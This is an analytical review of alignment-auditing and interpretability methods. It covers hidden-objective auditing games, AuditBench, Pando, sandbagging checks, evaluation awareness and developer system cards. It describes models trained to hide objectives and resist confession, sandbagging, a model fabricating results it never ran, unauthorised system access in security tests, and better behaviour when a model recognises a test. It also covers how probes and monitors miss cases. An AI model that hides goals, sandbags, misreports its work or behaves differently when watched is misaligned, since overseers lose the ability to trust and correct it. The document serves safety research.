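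A type of study that is weak evidence for some claims can be strong evidence for others. Studies without a comparison group usually get the lowest rating as evidence of a treatment's effects. But one such study of more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy gave reliable rates of bleeding (1.64 per 1,000 people) and perforation (0.85 per 1,000). It needed no comparison group because these events are rare in people who have not had the procedure. Similarly, a linear probe can be sufficient when an auditor only needs an alarm.

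The starting level has changed as well. *GRADE Guidelines* explains how to use ROBINS-I, a tool for directly assessing hidden differences between patients. A dental review, *Does immediate dentin sealing influence postoperative sensitivity*, explains that reviewers using this tool start non-randomised evidence at high and lower the rating for the problems they find. Guyatt and colleagues keep the lower starting level in their simplified version of GRADE and expect both routes to end at the same rating. The starting level is therefore a shortcut, and reviewers can examine the studies more closely instead.

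A catalogue of interpretability methods could use a method's usual rung in the same way, as a default until someone fills in the record. But a rung, unlike a GRADE rating, doesn't measure certainty. A careful probing experiment can make it nearly certain that a label is decodable. Reviewers use GRADE to rate evidence about a question they have already chosen, so an equivalent for interpretability would need a starting level for each combination of method and claim. A probe would start high for "this label is decodable" and low for "the model uses this information".

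Written rules would not remove the need for judgement either. Some medical reviewers treat a study as having a high risk of bias if it has one serious flaw, others require two, and at least one team required three. Guyatt and colleagues consider a threshold of one or two reasonable and want reviewers to state which they used. They also report that raters often disagree when using RoB 2, a detailed tool for assessing trials. Guarantee records would need a test like the one in *From the Trenches* (Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues, 2012), in which two reviewers independently applied GRADE to evidence from three systematic reviews.

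GRADE considers publication bias, while the guarantee record leaves out unsuccessful attempts. Guyatt and colleagues cite an investigation of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency considered 38 trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the 36 it considered negative or questionable, 22 were not published and 11 were published as positive. Even an accurate record for every published trial would have left readers too optimistic about the drugs. A guarantee record covers only one use of a method, so auditors need to report separately the other probes, layers or circuits that the researchers tried before they found one that worked.

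## Testing the schemes on models with planted behaviours

A scheme that classifies tools by ancestry, object or guarantee would pass a fair version of the prediction test if a tool's class predicted how much it would help an auditor. The test would be fair because nobody uses audit results to define the classes. Researchers can run it on models with planted behaviours, since they know what the auditor should find.

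### Four teams and one hidden objective

In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), four teams competed to find a model's hidden objective. The model was like the one in the automated NLA audit, which added chocolate to recipes to please reward models. The trainers invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make. They taught Claude 3.5 Haiku about these errors through made-up documents, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited errors it hadn't been trained to exploit, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models.

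After a period of open investigation, each team was told one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain it and list the others with the same cause. Three teams succeeded. They found the small part of the training data that described the errors, and could then read the full list there or ask the model for it. The fourth team, which had no access to the training data, failed. This fits Anthropic's view that data access was crucial, but it is weak evidence, because a single failure had a one-in-four chance of falling on that team even if access made no difference.

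The teams also chatted with the model, asked it to rate its own personality, and wrote the opening words of its replies. The best-performing team needed only one researcher and 90 minutes with an SAE. It prompted the model with a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and looked through the active features until it found one that responded to training texts about the errors. Anthropic later found that an ordinary search for documents similar in meaning to that sentence worked equally well, so the SAE's success was not evidence that it had extracted something the model was hiding.

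The SAE was more useful for explaining an odd reply, an omelette recipe with chocolate in it. Searching the training data for similar text finds only other recipes, but SAE features for reward-model errors were active while the model wrote this one. Researchers switched these features on and off and concluded that the features caused the model to add chocolate. The SAE therefore gave evidence of association first, then evidence from intervention.

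### Thirteen sets of tools on 56 models

Four teams are too few for comparing tools, and people can't repeat an audit once they know the answer. AuditBench uses an AI agent as the auditor instead. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* had already described an agent that found 7 of 10 planted behaviours just by talking to the models.

Sheshadri and colleagues planted each of 14 behaviours in four versions of Llama 3.3 70B. They trained two versions on conversations that demonstrate the behaviour and two on documents that describe it. They then trained all four not to confess to it. They trained one version of each pair to imitate transcripts with the confessions removed, and for the other they used a method called KTO, which also penalised the original confessions.

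The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and had an extra tool in 12 of the 13 set-ups. At the end it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the audit counted as a success if any of them was right. The researchers ran each set-up 16 times on each model, for a total of 896 runs per set-up.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The best tools were "scaffolded" black-box tools, in which another AI model writes up to 100 varied inputs and the agent receives all the replies at once. The agent succeeded in 58.0% of audits with scaffolded text completion, which makes the audited model continue plain text outside the usual chat format. It succeeded in 53.2% when the scaffolded tool made the audited model write the user's messages, and in 51.6% when the tool wrote the start of the model's replies. Without scaffolding, these techniques did no better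 than chat alone.

The researchers tested five white-box tools. Two were steering vectors, one meant to make the model more honest and the other derived from the opening words of confessions. The others were SAE features, activation oracles and the logit lens, which applies the model's final step to an earlier layer's activations to see which words they would produce. The tools' average benefit depended on how the researchers had trained the model.

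| Planted through | Training against confession | Average change from chat alone with a white-box tool |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation | +6.7 points (40.2% to 46.9%) |
| Conversations | Imitation | +0.9 points (33.5% to 34.4%) |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | KTO | −3.8 points |

In the last group, no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 points. The large gains from scaffolded text completion came mainly from models trained on documents, on which it succeeded more than 80% of the time. This is unsurprising, since the tool makes a model write the kind of text it was trained on.

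When Sheshadri and colleagues presented the benchmark on the forum LessWrong, one commenter was surprised that white-box tools did not do better. The researchers had trained the models to resist questioning but not to resist white-box tools, so those tools should have had an advantage. Another commenter agreed but thought the result was mostly evidence against today's white-box tools, since many quite different ones remain untried.

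In a later comparison, too, access to internals gave no clear advantage. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* presents two methods that compare a trained model with a reference model. The white-box method isolates the main direction in which training changed the weights, and the black-box method amplifies differences between the two models' next-token scores. The two methods performed about equally well on AuditBench. The white-box method improved greatly on earlier results for models trained on documents but stayed near the baseline for models trained on conversations.

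### Evidence that the agent failed to use

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent, by giving the tools' outputs directly to a classifier. Some tools that produced good evidence in this test did not help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap.

Part of the gap arose because the agent neglected its tools. It never used unscaffolded text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. It also failed to recognise what good evidence meant. For example, one model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The SAE found features for the input and output formats of such problems, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code.

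Other tools made the agent less successful. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to misalignment they did not have, and the agent's success rate fell to 22.3%. It fell to 30.9% when the agent could read summaries of test conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone. But Petri raised the number of successes from 17 to 41 out of 64 on models that defer to users who are wrong.

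The SAE also helped in some cases. For one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, it raised the number of successful audits from 1 to 8 out of 16, compared with 14 for activation oracles and 15 for scaffolded prefilling.

### When a model's explanation is missing or misleading

White-box tools can seem more useful than they are if the auditor could have learned the same thing by asking the model. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) controls for this by varying whether the model explains itself. Each of its 720 small models makes a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to buy a car, based on ten labelled fields such as colour and horsepower. The hidden rule is a decision tree that uses one to four of the fields. Some models learned to explain their rule correctly, some were not trained to explain it, and some learned to give a confident explanation that names only irrelevant fields.

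An AI auditor sees ten inputs with the model's decisions and tries to predict its decisions on 90 others. It may also receive the output of one tool on the same ten inputs. Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how much a white-box tool can improve the best possible accuracy:

gain ≤ √(I/2),

where I is the information the tool's output adds about the decision once the auditor has the ten examples, the explanation and the new input. If I is zero, the tool cannot help. For a gain of 5 percentage points, I must be at least 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 nats (a unit of information).

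The table shows the percentage of decisions that the auditor predicted correctly.

| What the auditor received besides the ten examples | No explanation training | Correct explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Input gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| SAE features ranked by gradient | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
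| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Similarity of activations to token vectors | 74.6 | 73.5 | 75.1 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

A correct explanation was more useful than any white-box tool. When the explanation was missing or misleading, the two gradient methods helped most. None of the other four white-box tools improved on the examples by more than half a point under any condition.

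The gains from gradients are modest. Zhong and colleagues also tried a program that had no access to the models' internals but knew that every rule was a decision tree. It scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5%, nearly as high as relevance patching when explanations were misleading. An auditor who knew what kind of rule to expect could therefore have got much of the benefit from the ten examples alone.

Zhong and colleagues then examined what the tools' scores depended on. Whether a field was part of the rule accounted for about 56% of the variation in the relevance patching scores and 19% for plain gradients, but at most 2.3% for the logit lens and the SAE methods they analysed. The logit lens scores depended mostly on which field was being scored. These scores showed that the model had information about a car's colour, for example, but not whether colour affected its decision. Similarly, decoding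 sentiment from a model does not show that the model uses it.

### What the classes predict

The next table classifies the tools by all three schemes. The evidence column describes each tool's output before any follow-up experiment.

| Tool | Ancestry | Object | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AuditBench** | | | | |
| Scaffolded text completion | Prompting | Whole model | Intervention on the input | Best overall |
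| Plain text completion | Prompting | Whole model | Intervention on the input | No gain |
| Honesty steering | Probes | Direction | Intervention | Harmful |
| Confession steering | Probes | Direction | Intervention | Helped on some models |
| SAE features | Sparse coding | Feature | Association | Little gain |
| Logit lens | Decoding through the output layer | Activation | Association | Little gain |
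| Activation oracle | Language-model decoders | Activation | Association | Helped on some models |
| **Pando** | | | | |
| Input gradients, relevance patching | Input gradients | Input | Association (debatable) | Helped |
| Logit lens, token similarity | Decoding through token vectors | Activation | Association | No clear gain |
| SAE features ranked by gradient | Sparse coding and gradients | Feature | Association | No gain |
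| Circuit tracing | Sparse coding and gradients | Feature | Estimated intervention | No clear gain |

Every scheme puts the two steering tools in the same class, and does the same with the two versions of text completion. Yet one steering tool was harmful while the other was among the two best white-box tools, and one version of text completion succeeded far more often than the other. The schemes could not have predicted these differences, which depended on how often a tool produced false leads and how much work it left to the agent.

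The schemes differ more on Pando. Four of its six white-box tools failed to help, so always predicting failure is right four times. Predicting each tool's result from the other members of its object class is right for all six. Predicting from ancestry is also right for all six if SAE features and circuit tracing count as descendants of sparse coding. But both tools also use gradients, and if they are grouped with the gradient methods, predicting from ancestry is right for only two. Predicting from the kind of causal evidence is wrong for two tools and gives no clear prediction for the other four.

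This is weak support for sorting by object, since the classes are tiny and the results were known before anyone sorted the tools. A more specific explanation is that gradients estimate how much each field affects the decision, which is close to what the auditor had to work out. If so, the claim in a guarantee record would be a better guide than the rung. Circuit tracing is an awkward case because it also estimates effects on the output, but it does so for learned features, which the auditor had to translate into the ten fields. To test this explanation properly, someone would need to predict the results for new tools in advance.

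### Finding a lead and justifying a conclusion

Guarantees may also predict so little because finding a lead and justifying a conclusion require different strengths. *From Hallucination to Reliability* (2025) discusses a similar distinction, which Karl Popper made influential, between how people arrive at a hypothesis and how they test it. A lead only has to be worth checking, so a tool for finding leads can be useful despite some false alarms if it covers many possibilities. To justify a conclusion, an auditor needs controls that rule out other explanations.

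AuditBench mostly rewards finding leads. An agent that makes one correct guess and nine wrong ones gets full credit, and does not have to identify which guess is right. This may be why tools whose outputs prove very little did so well.

One AuditBench model praised the work of Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this with chat alone. When a scaffolded tool made the model write the user's messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. These messages gave the agent the idea of comparing how the model treated people from different AI companies, though they were hardly evidence of favouritism themselves. With this tool, the agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of one version of the model and 14 of 16 audits of another.

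Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, provide an example of a useful lead that would make poor proof. They train a small add-on that makes a model describe its own learned behaviours, and it helped the AuditBench agent more than any earlier tool they compared. They also tried it on two models that another research group had trained to sandbag, meaning to underperform on purpose. Ten detection methods had previously failed on these models. With the add-on, 33.0% of their replies reported some kind of sandbagging, but so did 15.8% of replies from similar models that did not sandbag. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model sandbags. A single such report should raise this to

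(0.1 × 0.330) / (0.1 × 0.330 + 0.9 × 0.158) ≈ 19%.

That is enough reason to investigate the model further, but not to conclude that something is wrong with it. On a reconstruction of Anthropic's reward-model test, the add-on revealed 16 of the 52 behaviours but not their common cause, so an auditor would still have had to explain them.

The division between finding and justifying is not sharp, though. *From Hallucination to Reliability* describes the objection that scientists choose which ideas to pursue partly by judging whether the source is reliable. For example, the developers of the protein-prediction system AlphaFold had theoretical reasons to expect accurate predictions before large-scale testing. AuditBench supports this objection, since false confessions from honesty steering took time the agent could have spent on better leads. A tool for finding leads therefore has to be reliable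 enough to make its leads worth checking.

There is less evidence about which tools help with justification. In Pando, a false rule leads to wrong predictions, so the auditor cannot hide it among nine other guesses. The gradient methods may have helped there because they give information about what affects the decision. A more direct test is the earlier one, in which an AI agent had to tell which edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Anthropic reports that an SAE, like the other tools that only read activations, did no better than the transcript alone.

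The data therefore fit the idea that leads and justifications need different strengths, but do not test it well. A better experiment would score the same audits twice, once for whether the guesses included the correct behaviour and once for how well the auditor could tell correct guesses from false ones. If the idea is right, different tools should often do best on the two scores.

### How the test models were made

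All these comparisons depend on how researchers planted the behaviours. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to plant harmless behaviours, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the methods so that models with the same planted behaviour showed it about equally often. The success of white-box tools still varied widely, and the ranking of training methods often changed from one behaviour to another.

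The most realistic of the seven methods added examples of the behaviour to a stage of the model's original training. The resulting models were usually among the hardest to interpret. The researchers also trained new models on the first models' replies. An auditor using activation oracles identified the behaviour in 16.3% of tests on the new models, compared with 41.1% on models trained with the seven standard methods. This may be because the new models learned from more natural replies and did not pick up the odd style of the original training data.

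Planted behaviours may therefore be easier to find than natural ones. Training on documents that describe a behaviour may also make it easier to find. In a discussion of the auditing contest, one of the Anthropic researchers wrote that 2.4% of the texts the model produced from an empty prompt contained information about the reward-model errors. The researcher expected that this would almost never happen if the documents had been part of the model's early training.

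Training can also damage a model in ways that make the results misleading. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) argue in *How to Train Your Model Organism* that a test model should show the planted behaviour while keeping the original model's knowledge, conversational ability and natural way of reasoning. The Pando models they examined scored 86% of the original model's level for conversation but only 47% for natural reasoning. When they retrained 80 of these models with DPO, a method that uses pairs of better and worse replies, much of the damage disappeared. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities recovered most, so its poor result in Pando may be partly due to damaged models.

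Wang and colleagues then planted three biases, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients, in models that answer medical questions. An AI auditor examined 163 of these models and did best on the race bias, followed by gender and then age. All three white-box tools helped with race, but steering reduced the average score for age by 0.21 on a five-point scale. Without white-box tools, the auditor tended to do better when the models mentioned the bias more often in their written reasoning (a correlation of 0.79).

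Biases were not always easier to find in models that stayed closer to the original. The Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens, revealed more about the race bias in models with better medical knowledge, but less about the gender bias in models with better conversational ability. These correlations do not show that preserving a model's abilities makes it easier or harder to audit.

There is a simple way to limit the damage. If W₀ stands for the original weights and W₁ for the weights after training, researchers can use

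W = (1 − q)W₀ + qW₁.

For one model with the age bias, q = 0.8 kept the bias at about its full strength while bringing the model closer to the original on other measures. At q = 0.6 or below, the bias became too weak for the tests.

Some features of the test models could make their behaviours harder to find than natural ones. The AuditBench models were explicitly trained not to confess, and a model with an accidental flaw might not have had such training. The training data for KTO also contained a mistake that made many of those models invent replies from the user. Sheshadri and colleagues found the mistake, retrained the models and repeated the experiments, so their current figures differ from those they first published.

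The results depend on the auditor as well as the model being tested. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, is much weaker than the best models of late 2026, and a stronger agent might make better use of a list of SAE features. Szablewski and colleagues also got most of their best results by comparing a test model with a version that lacked the planted behaviour. Auditors of a new frontier model often have no such version.

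## Matching an audit's conclusions to the guarantees they need

An auditor usually finishes with many leads and a few experiments, and has to turn them into sentences that other people will rely on. Guarantee records help if the auditor checks each sentence against them before publishing it:

1. State the conclusion in one sentence that could turn out to be false, and name the version of the model it is about.
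2. Find the weakest guarantee that would support the sentence, by writing down a minimum for each entry of the record.
3. Compare these minimums with the records of the methods used.
4. If no record meets them all, weaken the sentence or gather the missing evidence.

An auditor should set the minimums before seeing the results, because afterwards they may be tempted to choose ones that the evidence happens to meet. They also can't combine the best entries from different records. If a probe predicts refusals on 10,000 prompts and an ablation changes refusals on 50, the auditor can't conclude that the ablation would change refusals on the 10,000 without assuming that the feature works the same way on all of them.

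The table shows the minimums for four conclusions that an audit might reach.

| Conclusion | Kind of evidence | Inputs to cover | Main rival to exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| This model has a hidden objective | Intervention, which can be on the prompt | A few situations where the objective predicts unusual behaviour | The model has a habit but no objective |
| This feature caused this answer | Counterfactual | One run | Any change of this size would have altered the answer |
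| This probe will flag such cases in use | Association | Inputs like those in use | The probe tracks something that accompanies the cases only in the test data |
| This model has no hidden objective | Any kind that covers the inputs | Every relevant input | The objective exists, but the tests did not reveal it |

### Showing that something is present

To show that a model has a hidden objective, an auditor needs to find and confirm only one, however many inputs remain untested. A single odd reply is not enough to confirm it. Suppose a model keeps recommending software from one company. It might be trying to increase that company's sales, or it might only be reflecting praise for the software in its training data. The auditor could ask it to summarise a report on the software's security flaws. A model influenced only by the praise would probably summarise the report fairly, while one promoting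 sales might leave out the worst flaws. If the model leaves out such flaws in several similar tasks and denies any preference when asked, the auditor has good evidence of a hidden objective without looking inside the model.

The number of leads also matters. Suppose an auditor follows up 200 false leads with a test that wrongly confirms 1% of them. The chance of at least one false confirmation is

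1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

Repeating the test on new prompts would remove most of these errors, provided the test doesn't make the same mistake each time.

The claim "this feature caused this answer" is about a single run, so an average effect over other prompts can't establish it. The auditor has to replay the run with the same prompt, weights and random numbers, and change only the feature. If the answer changes, it depended on the feature in that run. The auditor should also try random changes of the same size. If those change the answer too, the effect isn't specific to the feature. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because another component may have compensated.

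If nobody recorded the random numbers, the auditor can still give a range for the probability that the answer depended on the feature. Suppose the model gives this answer in 80% of repeated runs, but in only 30% when the feature is switched off. Of every 100 sets of random numbers, at most 30 produce the answer both with and without the feature, and at least 10 must do so, because 80 and 30 add up to 10 more than 100. So of the 80 sets that normally produce the answer, between 50 and 70 would not have produced it without the feature, which puts the probability between 62.5% and 87.5%. The auditor could write that the answer probably depended on the feature, and give this range.

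### A probe that has to work on new inputs

A probe can flag a behaviour without showing what causes it, so association is enough to support the conclusion "This probe will flag such cases in use". But the association has to hold on new inputs. The theory of transportability in causal inference gives conditions for carrying a result from one population to another. A probe will catch the same share of real cases in use as it did in the test if the activations for those cases have the same distribution in both. The same condition on the activations for harmless cases keeps the share of false alarms the same.

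Most of a probe's alarms may be false even if it does well on a test set. Suppose a probe catches 90% of deceptive conversations and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. In a test set that is half deceptive, about 99% of its alarms are correct. If, in actual use, only one conversation in 10,000 is deceptive, then a million conversations contain 100 deceptive ones, and the probe flags 90 of them along with about 10,000 honest ones. Fewer than 1% of its alarms are then correct, although its error rates on deceptive and honest conversations are the same as before.

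The activations in use may also differ from those in the probe's training data. Joshi and colleagues point out that a concept may occupy a subspace of several dimensions, while a linear probe finds only the direction that best predicts the label in its training data. Probes trained on different data may then find different directions, each of which captures only part of the concept. An auditor can test for this by leaving a whole category of data out of training, such as by training a probe on lies about money and test results, then testing it on lies about permissions. A random split of one dataset is a much easier test because the training and test examples are so similar.

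If the probe passes only the easier test, the auditor should write that the probe detected 90% of deceptive conversations from the same source as its training data. To claim that it works in real use, the auditor would need a trial on real traffic, in which people check samples of both the flagged and unflagged conversations.

### Showing that something is absent

One confirmed instance is enough to prove that a model has a hidden objective, but harmless replies can't rule one out, however many there are. No current method supports the conclusion that a frontier model has no hidden objective. Proofs cover only small networks and precisely defined properties, random samples miss rare triggers, and other circuits may remain after one has stopped working.

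Finding nothing is still evidence, and its strength depends on how often the audit would have found an objective if there was one. Let π be the probability of a hidden objective before the audit and d the chance that the audit would detect it. If the audit never raises false alarms, the probability after it finds nothing is

π(1 − d) / (1 − πd).

Suppose π is 10%. An audit that would detect half of all hidden objectives lowers this to 5.3%. One that would detect 15%, about the best result the AI auditor with an NLA achieved on its test model, lowers it only to 8.6%. Getting below 1% takes a detection rate of about 91%. Auditors have to estimate d from planted objectives, which may be easier to find than natural ones, so the true probability could be higher than the formula suggests.

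An audit can also miss cases because the material it searches is incomplete. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The company scanned about 141,000 transcripts of runs in which it believed the model could have had internet access, and found three incidents. But the AI agents that gathered the transcripts had missed a set that also involved internet access. This set contained a fourth incident, which the scan could not have found however well it worked on the transcripts it received.

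Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. Finding all four is some evidence that the search works, but a search that detected only 47% of incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. The known incidents may also have been easier to detect than any that remain. Anthropic reports only what the search found, which the evidence supports, and doesn't make the stronger claim that there were no other incidents.

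### Interpretability evidence in developers' reports

Developers publish system cards, which describe the tests they ran on a new model, and some also publish risk reports, in which they argue that the danger from their models is acceptably low. For the Claude Mythos 5.1 *System Card* (September 2026), Anthropic used interpretability to check whether the model's behaviour and written reasoning could be misleading the testers. An AI investigator used an NLA to read transcripts and look for places where the model's internal states differed from what it wrote. Claude grouped the findings into patterns, and people reviewed them.

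One pattern was awareness of fabrication. In a coding session with no tools for running code, the model compared two strategies for a game and wrote that in its runs one of them "wins decisively". The NLA's text for those words included "never actually ran it in the session". The transcript is enough to show that the claim was false, because the model had no way to run the game. The evidence that the model knew it was false is only correlational, since the activations might contain the fact that the session had no tools without the model having connected this to what it was writing. An auditor could test this by editing the NLA's text to say that the runs took place, steering the model with the difference, and checking whether it becomes more willing to stand by the result when questioned.

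The model also sometimes reasoned at length about whether to take a harmful action after it had apparently already decided to. Reading activations is not enough to show that this reasoning had no effect on the decision. The auditor would need to replace the reasoning with an argument against the action and see whether the model still took it.

Anthropic concludes that none of the patterns are "indicators of significant misalignment concerns". This is a reasonable judgement about the patterns, and the investigation suited the search for them because it concentrated on transcripts that monitoring had flagged as concerning. Extending the conclusion to the released model would need more evidence, because all the activations came from an early snapshot saved during training, so the inputs-covered entry doesn't include the final version.

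The same card describes a separate, black-box check for sandbagging. An AI grader rated 500 randomly chosen transcripts from chemical and biological tests and 300 from cybersecurity tests, and gave none of them more than 1 out of 10 for sandbagging. With 95% confidence, fewer than 0.6% of the chemical and biological transcripts and 1% of the cybersecurity transcripts would get a higher rating. These limits cover only sandbagging that the grader would detect. If it detected only one case in five, the limits on actual sandbagging would be about 3% and 5%. Anthropic's statement that it "generally did not see any signs" of sandbagging that would have affected the results is limited to what its search found.

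Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) uses stronger wording. Its summary says that the model "shows no new concerning alignment properties". Step 4 of the procedure would change this to "our tests found no new concerning alignment properties".

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) makes a broader claim about absence but states it as a probability: "Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely". The comparable heading in the February *Risk Report* (2026) was "No dangerous coherent misaligned goals". The August wording is better because it allows that misalignment could go undetected. The report also supports its claim with four arguments, based on experience with earlier models, deliberate attempts to produce misaligned models, the training of the current models, and the assessment of their alignment.

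Several arguments together can support a lower probability than any one of them, but only to the extent that they would fail for different reasons. If today's tests can't detect some kind of misalignment, similar tests may have missed it in earlier models too, and those models' good track record would add little. The record for this claim would therefore need to list an estimated detection rate for each kind of evidence and the weaknesses they share. The report lists some possible weaknesses, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. It also argues that safeguards would be somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe even if a model had such misalignment, so its case for safety does not depend entirely on showing that the misalignment is absent.

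Outside reviewers may have little more information than other readers. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August argument on behalf of the evaluation organisation METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal version of the report. Reviewers in this position can judge whether the conclusions follow from the stated evidence, but they can't check the experiments, so it is very important that each claim comes with its assumptions and the inputs it covers.

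### Does awareness of testing change behaviour?

For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, Anthropic turned its white-box findings into a score. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), an AI judge rates each transcript from 1 to 10 for signs that the model internally treats the situation as a test. A rating of 6 or more means that readings of the model's internals link this awareness to a particular choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

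Cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changes the model's behaviour.

Awareness of testing can make a model look better or worse than it is, so the direction of its effect matters. In the transcripts from Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found cases where the model apparently recognised a test and behaved well, and others where it took an unauthorised action because it thought the environment was fake. A rating of 6 also implies that awareness influenced a choice. A judge can't establish that just by reading the model's internal states, because someone has to suppress the awareness and see what the model does.

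Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Neel Nanda and colleagues, December 2025) describes an experiment Anthropic ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model misbehaved in 0% of Anthropic's existing alignment tests, apparently because it had become good at recognising them. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for awareness of testing, the rate rose to roughly 8%. This supports the claim that subtracting the vector increases misbehaviour on these tests. To conclude that the model had behaved well because it recognised the tests, an auditor must also rule out that subtracting the vector disrupted something else. Nanda and colleagues call this a core difficulty of such work.

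Readers still have to decide how much all this should affect the overall rating. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment remains low, but thinks that Anthropic's decisions about risk categories come down to "vibes". A company that set minimum requirements before testing would leave less room for such subjective decisions.

### Judging methods by proxy tasks

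Nanda and colleagues use the Sonnet 4.5 experiment to argue for pragmatic interpretability. Their team at Google DeepMind has stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks and now starts from a practical goal, such as stopping future models from behaving differently when tested. Those models don't exist yet, so the team chooses a proxy task, a measurable problem on a current model, and judges methods by how well they solve it. Success on a good proxy task should give the team reason to believe it is closer to the goal. The researchers try simple methods first, and complicated ones only if the simple ones fail.

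This approach grew partly out of disappointment with SAEs. Nanda and colleagues spent much of 2024 on them and measured progress by reconstruction error and sparsity, but could not say what a lower error meant if it was still above zero. Proxy tasks were more informative. They had expected probes built from a few SAE features to work better on unfamiliar data than ordinary probes, but these mostly did not. For Sonnet 4.5, the best steering vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not improve on it. Nanda and colleagues still recommend SAEs for discovering unexpected things about a model.

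Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out other explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail at the real goal. They see the failure of SAE probes on unfamiliar data as an example. The training data did not determine which features would keep working on other data, so good results on similar data were no reason to expect good results on different data.

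Nanda and colleagues partly anticipate this. They warn that a lie detector might score perfectly on a benchmark by catching only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now", and they recommend testing it on different data. In Joshi and colleagues' terms, such a test rules out the rival explanation that the detector responds only to admissions. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether to find rival explanations by experiment or from theory. Experiments have the better record here, since proxy tasks exposed the weakness of SAE probes before Joshi and colleagues explained it. But auditors can't report only success on a task, because readers need to know which other explanations the task left open.

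Which rivals matter depends on the task, as the minimums that Joshi and colleagues propose for identification show.

| Task | Minimum identification | Differences that do not matter |
|---|---|---|
| Binary classification | Affine | Any reversible linear mixing of the variables, plus a shift |
| Steering | Blockwise | Mixing among the variables that make up one concept |
| Knowledge editing | Elementwise | The order and scale of the individual variables |

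An affine change replaces the activations h with Ah + b, where A is an invertible matrix and b is a fixed vector. A flat boundary between two classes stays flat after this change. For steering, if politeness takes up two dimensions and honesty another two, it may not matter how an auditor describes the politeness dimensions, as long as none of them mixes in honesty. To edit a country's capital in the model without changing its population, the auditor must find the individual variable for the capital.

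The minimum guarantee for classification is easy to meet, because training a probe directly on a model's activations doesn't require choosing axes. The probe can still fail on new data, because affine identification preserves any flat boundary that separates the classes but doesn't guarantee that the probe will learn one that works beyond its training data.
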